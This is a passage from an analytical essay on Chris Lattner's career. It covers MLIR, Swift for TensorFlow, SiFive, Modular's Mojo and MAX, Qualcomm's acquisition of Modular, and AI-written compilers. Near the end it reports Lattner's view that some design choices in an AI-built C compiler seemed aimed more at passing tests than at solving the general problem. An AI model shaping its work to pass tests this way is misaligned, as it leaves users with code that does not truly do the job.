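MLIR's general-purpose optimization passes can handle operations invented after the passes were written, because whoever defines an operation can declare facts about it. For example, if an operation is declared to have no side effects, a pass can delete it when nothing uses its result. If nothing is declared, passes must leave the operation alone, since it might have side effects. MLIR also forbids operations inside a function from using values defined outside it, so the compiler can work on many functions at once on different cores, which LLVM could not.

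### A matrix multiplication at three levels

Take two matrices, A and B, each with 64 rows and 64 columns. To find the number in row i and column j of their product, a program multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds up the 64 results. At the top level this is all one operation:

```
%C = linalg.matmul
       ins(%A, %B : tensor<64x64xf32>, tensor<64x64xf32>)
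       outs(%Z : tensor<64x64xf32>) -> tensor<64x64xf32>
```

Here `f32` means a 32-bit floating-point number, and `%Z` is a matrix of zeros to which the operation adds the products. The code identifies the operation as a matrix multiplication, so the compiler can use the rules of algebra. Suppose the program then multiplies the result by a column of 64 numbers, x. Computing (A×B)×x takes 266,240 multiplications, while A×(B×x) takes 8,192 and gives the same answer apart from rounding. The compiler could also combine the matrix multiplication with the next operation, or send the whole multiplication to an accelerator that has circuits for multiplying matrices.

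For an ordinary processor, the compiler lowers the operation to loops. The tensors become areas of memory, which MLIR calls `memref`:

```
affine.for %i = 0 to 64 {
  affine.for %j = 0 to 64 {
    affine.for %k = 0 to 64 {
      %a = affine.load %A[%i, %k] : memref<64x64xf32>
      %b = affine.load %B[%k, %j] : memref<64x64xf32>
      %c = affine.load %C[%i, %j] : memref<64x64xf32>
      %p = arith.mulf %a, %b : f32
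      %s = arith.addf %c, %p : f32
      affine.store %s, %C[%i, %j] : memref<64x64xf32>
    }
  }
}
```

The compiler can now change the order of the work. The three matrices take up 48 kilobytes, more than the fastest cache on many processors holds, so the compiler can split the loops to work on 16-by-16 blocks of one kilobyte each. It can also give different rows of C to different cores, because each value of `%i` fills a different row. The `affine` dialect lets the compiler check that such changes are safe. It allows only simple positions, such as `%i + 2`, inside the square brackets, so the compiler can work out exactly which repetitions use the same number.

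The last step produces LLVM IR. This is part of the innermost loop:

```
%row = mul i64 %i, 64
%pos = add i64 %row, %k
%ptr = getelementptr float, ptr %A, i64 %pos
%a   = load float, ptr %ptr
; similar code loads %b and %c
%p   = fmul float %a, %b
%s   = fadd float %c, %p
```

The rows and columns are now arithmetic on addresses. LLVM can still detect that `%row` stays the same as `%k` increases, and calculate it once outside the inner loop. It then chooses the processor's instructions and registers, which MLIR's *Multi-Level Intermediate Representation Overview* explicitly leaves to LLVM. But LLVM would have difficulty detecting that the program could have multiplied B by x first. *MLIR Overview*, a tutorial that follows a similar path, adds a level between loops and LLVM for the matrix instructions in Nvidia's GPUs.

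### Wide adoption, separate dialects

The 2020 paper cited adoption as its main evidence. More than 26 dialects were in development, seven projects were replacing their own infrastructure with MLIR, and 14 multinational companies had endorsed it. These numbers measure interest better than quality. The paper's most concrete result was a compiler for lattice regression, a machine-learning technique that produces fast, easily interpreted models. The compiler took three person-months to build and made one production model up to eight times as fast. Its predecessor relied on C++ templates, so any proper compiler would probably have achieved some of that gain.

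Many more projects have since adopted MLIR. Those named in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* (Lattner, 2025) include OpenXLA, the open-source project around XLA; Triton, a language for writing kernels (small programs that each run one operation on an accelerator); and parts of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. The compiler in PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, uses Triton to generate kernels by default, according to *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, a mid-2026 newsletter article by maderix. Compilers for Fortran and for quantum computers also use MLIR.

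In a 2025 article in the series "Democratizing AI Compute", Lattner writes that his goal was to unify how compilers are built, and that MLIR succeeded at this beyond his hopes. But it did not achieve a wider aim, a common platform that would let AI models run well on any maker's chips. Engineers, led by Google's, contributed dialects for AI very early, and nobody had clear authority to reject them. Many of those dialects suited TensorFlow but fitted PyTorch and generative AI badly. Then most of MLIR's early developers left Google, many for hardware companies, where they built competing private products on the shared dialects and stopped coordinating. Lattner knew of no software based on these dialects that matched CUDA for running large language models on Nvidia's chips. Even Triton, by his estimate, fell 15–20% short. He rated MLIR's AI dialects on seven tests and marked them lowest for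 avoiding fragmentation.

He partly blames himself for encouraging people to aim beyond a shared toolkit, and says his biggest lesson was not to scale a project before its foundations are settled. By then he was also running Modular, which sold a competing AI platform, so he had a commercial reason to judge the shared dialects inadequate. But the 2020 paper had already warned that letting everyone customise the IR risked fragmentation, and that a purely technical solution was unlikely.

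This risk comes from MLIR's design, which lets two companies invent incompatible dialects, whereas LLVM's front ends and back ends fit together because they all use one IR. MLIR reduces the work of building an AI compiler, which was the problem Lattner had inside Google, but neither company can feed its programs to the other's back end without writing a translator. The project has since set up separate groups to oversee the core and the dialects. Lattner would go further and give the AI dialects a different name.

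### Swift for TensorFlow

At Google, Lattner also backed an alternative to Python, the language nearly everyone used to write machine-learning models. He argued for a language whose compiler could differentiate programs, and he thought Swift could be that language. By his own account, he conceived Swift for TensorFlow, wrote the first prototype and recruited the team.

Training a model means adjusting its numbers, or parameters, to reduce its errors. To do this, the software needs derivatives, which give how much the result changes when a parameter changes slightly. Here is a model with two parameters, `w` and `b`, applied to the input 2:

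```
struct Model: Differentiable {
  var w: Float
  var b: Float
}
let start = Model(w: 4, b: 3)
let slope = gradient(at: start) { m in m.w * 2 + m.b }
// slope.w is 2, slope.b is 1
```

The model's result is 4×2+3, or 11. Raising `w` by 0.01 would raise the result by 0.02, so the derivative for `w` is 2. Most Python frameworks find derivatives by recording a program's operations as it runs and working backwards through the recording. The Swift compiler does most of this before the program runs. It finds the instructions that depend on the parameters and affect the result, warns about any it can't differentiate, and writes a second function that calculates the derivatives. This works on ordinary numbers and types the programmer defines, as well as tensors.

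The team originally left Python because of a technique called graph program extraction, not differentiation. When the project launched in April 2018, TensorFlow (2018) called the technique "a cornerstone of our design". The compiler would split a program in advance into one part for the accelerator and another for the ordinary processor. According to a statement quoted by Packt Hub, the team found Python too dynamic for this and drew up a shortlist of Swift, Rust, Julia and C++. It rejected Rust and C++ as too hard to use. It preferred Swift to Julia because Swift had a larger community and was more like Python, and because the team, led by Swift's inventor, knew the language's internals.

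The team later gave up graph program extraction, the feature that had ruled out Python. Saeta, Shabalin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Swift for TensorFlow* that models often depend on settings known only when a program runs, so the compiler didn't have enough information in advance. They switched to recording operations at run time and sending the recording to XLA, and described the method in a separate paper with collaborators from PyTorch, a Python framework.

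Their paper, of which Lattner was a co-author, gives these results:

| Test | Swift for TensorFlow | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier on 32 TPU cores | 96 minutes | JAX: 90 minutes; TensorFlow: 59 minutes |
| Training a smaller classifier on one Nvidia GPU | 1,827 images a second | PyTorch: 2,462; TensorFlow: 2,390 |
| Adapting a small model on a Pixel 3 phone | 128 milliseconds, 4.2 MB of memory | TensorFlow Lite: 266 milliseconds, 12.3 MB; with a hand-written operation: 63 milliseconds, 6.2 MB |

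Saeta and colleagues describe the TPU times as approximately equivalent and note that some of the rival code had received more tuning for the benchmark. Their description is fair for JAX, Google's newer Python library, but Swift took 63% longer than TensorFlow. On the GPU, Swift ran at about three-quarters of PyTorch's speed. The phone test is the best evidence for Lattner's claim. Swift used the least memory, and one Swift program handled both training on a server and adaptation on the phone, while the alternatives combined Python with Java and C++. Lattner says Google shipped work from the project on all Pixel phones.

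Some people outside Google were enthusiastic. Howard (2019), in *fast.ai Embracing Swift for Deep Learning*, announced that his popular course would include two lessons on Swift, taught with Lattner. But researchers already had Python's libraries for handling data and drawing charts, and Swift had few equivalents. Swift could call the Python libraries, which made switching easier but left programmers dependent on Python. A participant in fast.ai's forum thread *S4TF is Dead, Long live SwiftTorch?* wrote that the course's main interest had been writing fast kernels in the same language as the rest of a model, and that this wasn't worth the compiler work and the missing libraries.

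JAX further weakened the case for Swift for TensorFlow. It differentiates Python programs and compiles them with XLA for different chips, so it offered much of what Swift for TensorFlow had promised without a new language. A participant in *Welp! Swift for TensorFlow Archived*, a thread on the Julia language's forum, suggested that this was why Google no longer needed Swift. Compiler-based differentiation didn't depend on Swift either. Enzyme, a later system, works on LLVM IR, so it could support any language that compiles to it.

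Google archived Swift for TensorFlow in February 2021, thirteen months after Lattner left. Alexis Gallagher, quoted in *Swift for TensorFlow Canceled* (2021), learned of the decision at one of the project's design meetings. The project's page calls it an experiment and lists its achievements, but gives no reason for ending it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Swift for TensorFlow project shuts down*, Google and the developers had not answered questions from the magazine InfoWorld by the evening of 16 February. Competition from JAX is a plausible explanation, but it is a guess.

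Differentiation stayed in the Swift compiler. A volunteer wrote in *Ongoing work on differentiable Swift* that the company PassiveLogic had become the feature's only main contributor, with far fewer people than Google had assigned to it.

### SiFive

In January 2020, Lattner moved from working on software for new chips to working on the chips themselves, joining SiFive as a senior vice president to lead platform engineering (SiFive, 2020). The inventors of RISC-V, an open instruction set, founded SiFive to sell ready-made processor designs that use it. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out. Most companies must pay for a licence to use Arm's, but anyone may build a RISC-V chip.

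Lattner writes that the board put him in charge of engineering and products for the whole RISC-V business that summer, when it also reorganised the company and hired a new chief executive. His résumé lists his title as president of engineering and product for his full two years there, but he can't have held it from the start. Lex Fridman introduced him on his podcast in October 2020 as senior vice president. Russell used the same title in December 2021, though it may have been out of date by then.

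Lattner says he personally created SiFive Intelligence, a line of AI processors with an approach he calls "software first". His teams also introduced the P550, the company's first out-of-order processor, which runs each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready rather than in program order. SiFive has since released a third generation of it.

He also says SiFive's valuation rose about fivefold in this period, from roughly $500 million at a funding round he dates to 2021 to $2.5 billion at the next in 2022. Even if both figures are right, they are weak evidence of his own contribution, because investors were also weighing a new chief executive and the prospects for RISC-V, and Lattner left in January 2022.

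At SiFive, he continued his work on MLIR by co-founding CIRCT, an open-source project to apply it to chip design. Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and their tools also use Verilog to pass designs to one another. According to CIRCT's website, Verilog is poorly suited to passing designs between tools, partly because it doesn't keep good track of where each piece of a design came from. An engineer who finds a fault late in the process may have trouble tracing it to the original code. LLVM IR wouldn't have been a good replacement because it represents programs, which carry out an addition when they reach that instruction, while an adder on a chip is a circuit that works at the same time as everything around it. With MLIR, the developers could define dialects for circuits and reuse the rest of the toolkit. LLVM's *Charting CIRCT* (2021) describes the aim as doing for hardware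 tools what LLVM had done for software.

Lattner writes that this work improved SiFive's "development flows" more than tenfold. He doesn't say whether he means the tools' running time, their memory use or engineers' time, so the figure is hard to interpret. The project spread beyond him and his employer. SiFive (2021) named twelve other employees as contributors. Lenharth and Demme (2022), engineers at SiFive and Microsoft, taught a tutorial on CIRCT at the Hot Chips conference after Lattner had left. HeiChips, a chip-design course, included CIRCT in 2025.

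## Modular and Qualcomm: one software layer for all AI chips, 2022–2026

On 4 January 2022 Lattner started Modular with Tim Davis, who had also worked at Google. MLIR had let every chipmaker build its own compiler with less work. Modular set out to build a single platform that would run AI models well on any maker's chips, which MLIR hadn't achieved.

### The bets of January 2022

Lattner lists the founders' "contrary" ideas in his résumé. The founders thought a company could make a big advance in AI software if it spent years on research first. They also expected inference (running a trained model to get answers) to become more important than training, and the world to need many kinds of accelerator. Lattner calls these ideas "heretical" for early 2022, before ChatGPT, but obvious today.

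Lattner wrote that after selling the company, and at least one of the bets was less heretical than he remembers. By 2022 Google had been using its own TPUs for years, and Lattner had pointed out in 2019 that accelerators were already widespread. The riskier bet was that one start-up could write good enough software for all these chips, when each chipmaker was already writing its own and Nvidia was far ahead.

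### Why CUDA dominates

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. The name covers a version of C++ for writing kernels, the driver and tools that run them, and a large collection of ready-made kernels for jobs such as matrix multiplication. Most AI developers use PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for them, so they never write CUDA code themselves.

In February 2025 Lattner began a series of articles, "Democratizing AI Compute", on how CUDA came to dominate and why nothing had replaced it. He credited Nvidia with making CUDA run on ordinary gaming cards, which students and researchers already owned, and with keeping old programs working on new chips. When neural networks took off in 2012, researchers trained them on those cards. Nvidia then helped the makers of AI frameworks get good performance from its GPUs. As CUDA gained users, more work on its libraries became worthwhile, and the improvements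 attracted more users.

OpenCL, which Apple proposed and Lattner worked on there, was supposed to be the open alternative. He blamed its failure largely on having a committee of competitors write the standard. The members had reasons to hide their plans for future chips from each other, so the standard changed slowly, and companies filled the gaps with their own incompatible extensions. OpenCL also had no shared implementation to build on. When Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices and are the fastest part of the chip, OpenCL gave programmers no good way to use them. OpenCL programs were portable, but they couldn't compete with programs that used Tensor Cores.

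AI compilers such as XLA and TVM, an open-source project that began at the University of Washington, instead generate kernels automatically from a description of the whole model. Lattner thought this had worked reasonably well while models used a modest set of standard operations, but generative AI made it much harder. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up a central step in language models by reorganising the calculation so that the GPU never has to write a huge intermediate table to its main memory. People worked that out by hand, and the compilers of the time wouldn't have found it. So Lattner wanted a language in which experts could write such kernels themselves, for more than one company's chips.

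The case for staying with CUDA is strong. Nvidia's libraries contain years of tuning that a rival has to match one operation at a time. Universities teach CUDA, and companies can hire people who know it. Nvidia also releases new chips with software written by engineers who knew the design long before outsiders did. Modular, which had fewer than 200 people even at its largest, had to catch up after each release while also supporting other companies' hardware. A customer that owns only Nvidia GPUs may gain little from portability beyond a stronger position when negotiating its next order.

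### How Mojo works

Mojo, Modular's programming language, looks like Python and can import Python libraries, but it is a separate compiled language and won't run every Python program. Researchers had to give up Python's syntax to use Swift for TensorFlow, and Modular avoided requiring that with Mojo. The abstract of a 2023 talk by Abdul Dakkak, Lattner and Jeff Niu described the aim as Python's ease of use with the performance of C++ and CUDA (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Mojo 1.0*). The compiler uses both MLIR and LLVM.

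Here is a kernel adapted from an example on Mojo's website. It adds two lists of numbers on a GPU:

```
def add_lists(x: TileTensor[...], y: TileTensor[...],
              total: TileTensor[mut=True, ...]):
    var n = global_idx.x
    if n < layout.size():
        total[n] = x[n] + y[n]
```

The function has no loop because the GPU runs it in many threads at once. Each thread has its own number, `global_idx.x`, and adds one pair. If the lists have 1,000 entries and the program starts threads in blocks of 256, it needs four blocks, which makes 1,024 threads. The `if` line stops the last 24 threads from writing past the end of the list.

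A CUDA programmer would recognise nearly all of this. The bigger difference is in the square brackets, which hold information fixed when the program is compiled, such as the number type and data layout. The compiler makes a specialised version of the function for each combination the program uses.

This also helps with differences between chips. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. A common way to sum one number from each thread in a group is to add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. That takes five steps for 32 threads and six for 64. In Mojo the group size can be a compile-time value, so one source file compiles to a five-step kernel for Nvidia and a six-step kernel for AMD, and neither checks which chip it is on at run time.

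Some chip differences can't be expressed as a number. Matrix circuits vary a lot between makers, and a fast kernel may need separate code for each. Mojo lets programmers write each version as a branch in the same file, and the compiler discards the branches that don't apply. Programmers can also write PTX, Nvidia's assembly-like language, but that part of the program will then run only on Nvidia hardware. "Write once" is therefore accurate for simple kernels like the one above, but the most heavily tuned kernels may share only part of their code across chips.

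MAX is the software that runs whole models. It reads a model as a graph of operations, and its graph compiler combines neighbouring operations where it can. If a model multiplies two matrices and then adds a number to every result, one combined kernel can do the addition before the results leave the chip's fast memory. MAX then runs the kernels, most of which Modular wrote in Mojo, and answers requests from applications. Modular Cloud provides all of this as a paid service.

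### Speed, and what Modular released

Modular's best-known benchmark claim, made in 2023, was that Mojo could be 35,000 times as fast as Python. The test drew the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, and compared plain Python on one core with Mojo code that used vector instructions and every core of a large server. The result shows that plain Python is slow at arithmetic, which was well known. AI developers already avoid that problem by calling compiled libraries, so the relevant comparison is with CUDA.

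Researchers led by William Godoy of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made that comparison in a 2025 paper called *Mojo*. They wrote four scientific programs in Mojo and compared them with CUDA versions on an Nvidia H100 and with versions in HIP, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, on an AMD MI300A. Two of the programs, a grid calculation used in simulations and a test of memory speed, spend most of their time moving data, and on these Mojo was competitive with both companies' tools.

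Mojo had gaps in the other two programs, which do much more arithmetic. One estimates how well a drug molecule binds to a protein. Mojo fell behind on both chips when the rival compilers used "fast math", a setting that gives up some numerical accuracy for speed. The other, from quantum chemistry, has many threads adding to the same places in memory, which Mojo handled poorly on the AMD chip. The researchers also found Mojo programming still fairly low-level. These are good results for a language that hadn't reached version 1.0, but scientific kernels are only indirect evidence about serving language models, which is what Modular sells.

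Mojo 1.0 came out on 11 August 2026, two weeks after the sale to Qualcomm closed. Modular admitted that its frequent changes had made long-term projects hard to maintain, which was also the main complaint about early Swift. It promised that changes during the 1.x series would mostly be additions, without ruling out breaking ones. The release removed duplicate features, leaving one keyword for declaring variables and one pointer type. The compiler also catches more memory errors. For example, it warns about code that still refers to a list's old location after adding an item has forced the program to move the list. The package includes a debugger, an interactive prompt and support for the VS Code editor and Jupyter notebooks, according to the Russian news item *Mojo 1.0* (2026).

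Modular open-sourced Mojo's standard library in 2024, and nearly 200 outsiders had contributed to it by version 1.0. But the company kept the compiler closed for its first four years. Modular defended this in *Mojo🔥 is now open source!*, saying that small, close-knit teams are best at finding the "soul" of a language. Lattner and Apple had also decided to keep Swift closed at first.

| Part | Source code public since | Licence |
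|---|---|---|
| Mojo standard library | 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| MAX kernels | 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mojo compiler and tools | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| MAX graph compiler, runtime and hardware back ends | October 2026 | MAX License |

The last row is "source-available", which is weaker than open source. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* explains that anyone may modify MAX and sell products based on it without paying fees. But the company also wanted the licence to discourage hardware platforms from each making their own incompatible version, and it cited Lattner's article on MLIR as a warning. Lattner had offered GCC a compiler with hardly any conditions in 2005, but twenty years later, after he had watched companies build private products on MLIR's shared dialects, his company wanted some control over how others used its code.

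### Six vendors, and the money

According to Lattner's résumé, Modular raised $380 million in three funding rounds from investors including GV and General Catalyst. He says that by ModCon, Modular's conference on 18 August 2026, the company had shown it could serve models on accelerators from six vendors: GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Apple, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Qualcomm's neural processing units (NPUs).

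This is probably the best evidence that the design works, since a TPU and a gaming-style GPU have little in common. It doesn't show how fast the models ran, or how many ran on each chip. A chipmaker's customers would want to know whether Modular's software beats the maker's own, which is a much harder test than serving a model at all.

Modular had paying customers, and Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026) named the AI company MiniMax as one. It put the platform's traffic at billions of tokens, or pieces of words, a minute. That fits Lattner's figure of trillions a day, because one billion a minute is about 1.4 trillion a day. Both figures come from the company, and neither is a measure of how much money it made.

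Lattner also writes that Modular had nearly $150 million in the bank and "extensive runway" when Qualcomm bought it. *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* reported that Modular had raised $250 million at a $1.6 billion valuation nine months before the deal. If all that money arrived at once, Modular had spent at least $100 million of it in about ten months, and the rest would have lasted perhaps another fifteen months at the same rate. So Modular wasn't about to run out of money, but it would have needed a lot more revenue or another funding round before long.

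### The sale to Qualcomm

Qualcomm (2026) announced on 24 June that it had agreed to buy Modular. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips and wanted to sell AI hardware for data centres. Quartz (2026) valued the all-stock deal at $3.92 billion and reported that Modular's owners would receive up to 19.2 million new shares, a figure Manufacturing Dive attributed to a securities filing.

The deal closed on 28 July, and Qualcomm announced this the next day. The deal's value had fallen since June. In its quarterly report, Qualcomm (2026) valued Modular at about $3.1 billion, based on Qualcomm's share price on the closing date, and said it had paid mainly with 18 million shares. That is roughly $172 a share, compared with $204 in June. About three-quarters of the drop in the deal's value came from the lower share price, and the rest from issuing fewer shares than the maximum. The lower value was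 still nearly twice investors' valuation of Modular the previous autumn.

Four million of those shares, worth about $700 million, went to "certain executives" who have to stay for four years. The report doesn't name them, but Lattner and Davis are the obvious candidates. If Lattner is one of them, Qualcomm is paying him to stay longer than he did at Tesla (five months), Google (two and a half years) or SiFive (two years).

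Lattner is now executive vice president of Advanced AI Software and Platforms, in charge of Qualcomm's AI software strategy from small devices to data centres. Davis, who had been Modular's president, runs Modular as general manager and is a senior vice president, according to a forum post by Modular. Lattner said he sold the company to spread its technology much faster than a start-up could, and that he thought Qualcomm shared the goal of a unified platform.

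### Will Qualcomm keep it open?

The forum post promised an ecosystem "open to all hardware makers". Qualcomm (2026) made a similar promise when the deal closed and said Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud would continue as products. On that day's earnings call, chief executive Cristiano Amon said Modular would be "hardware-agnostic" and that he wanted to move the whole industry's AI software from closed to open systems (LSEG, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

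An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* pointed out that Modular's value depends on its software running well on everyone's chips, while its new owner is starting to sell its own inference chips. Qualcomm's revenue targets sharpen this conflict. It expects data-centre revenue of $5 billion in the financial year 2027 and $15 billion in 2029. In the quarter before the purchase, the part of its accounts that covers data centres and its government business took in $165 million.

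I think the incentives favour openness for now. A newcomer with few data-centre customers gains from software that already runs on the Nvidia GPUs potential customers own, because it makes a Qualcomm chip easier to try. That incentive would weaken if Qualcomm won a large share of the market. Its managers could do damage even without dropping support for rival chips, by having Modular's engineers tune the Qualcomm version first. Rival chipmakers also have a reason to be careful now, because Modular would need confidential details before launch to support a new chip well on its first day, and those details would go to a competitor's subsidiary.

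Developments since August are encouraging. Modular opened the Mojo compiler three weeks after the sale closed, and it removed the restrictions in MAX's licence on which devices people could use. It announced support for Qualcomm's accelerators, Trainium and TPUs at a single event. In August it planned to accept outside changes to the compiler by the end of the year, and Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026) reported in September that it had already started. In October Modular published the rest of MAX and said that an "alliance program" for developers and hardware makers would follow within months.

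The Apache licence matters most here, because Qualcomm can't withdraw it from code already released. If Qualcomm lost interest in other companies' chips, those companies could continue developing the Mojo compiler themselves. They would have less freedom with MAX, and they would have to find people who understood either one. The evidence so far also covers less than three months, when Qualcomm had good reason to reassure customers. A better test will come when Qualcomm needs the same engineers for a new Nvidia or AMD chip and a new chip of its own.

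### AI that writes software

Lattner has been both impressed by AI coding and worried about it. In October 2025 he discussed software craftsmanship with Jeremy Howard, who had taught the Swift lessons with him. Lattner said he used AI tools himself and thought people could use them well. But he worried that the tools encourage programmers to stop taking design and architecture seriously, and that someone who leaves the thinking to AI may lose years of learning.

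Four months later Lattner had an example from his own field, compilers. Anthropic had set sixteen copies of its Claude model to work in parallel on a C compiler. After about two weeks and $20,000 in usage fees, they had written roughly 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel for three families of processor. It still used GCC for one small part of the Linux startup process on Intel-type chips, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with its optimizer switched off.

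Lattner published an essay, "The Claude C Compiler", in February 2026. He was impressed that an AI system had kept a design coherent across a whole compiler, where earlier tools wrote one function at a time. He compared the result to a good textbook implementation that a strong team of students might produce, but he saw little new in it. Its structure resembled LLVM's, as one would expect from a model trained on decades of other people's compilers, and some of its design choices seemed meant more to pass the tests than to solve the general problem. He concluded that AI automates implementation, so deciding what to build and maintaining it become more important.

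Lattner's point about novelty fairly described that compiler, but AI systems have since found algorithms that were new to specialists, so it is no longer safe to assume that people will supply the ideas and machines the code. His point about maintaining software has held up better, and Modular's own behaviour supports it. When the company delayed outside contributions to the Mojo compiler in August, it cited "today's era of AI coding" as a particular reason to be deliberate about accepting them. Anyone can now generate a plausible compiler change in minutes, but someone who understands the compiler still has to decide whether to accept it.

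Lattner also wrote in the essay that rewriting and translating code is becoming a job for AI, which is awkward for Modular. If he is right, moving a CUDA kernel to an AMD chip takes much less work, which weakens Nvidia's hold on developers. But it also weakens the argument for a portable language, because a company could have an AI system maintain a separate version for each chip. Mojo's defenders can reply that each version needs its own tests, and that an AI system also benefits from a language that catches its mistakes. Modular seems to be counting on this, and version 1.0 came with instructions for AI coding agents on writing GPU kernels in Mojo and translating existing code into it.
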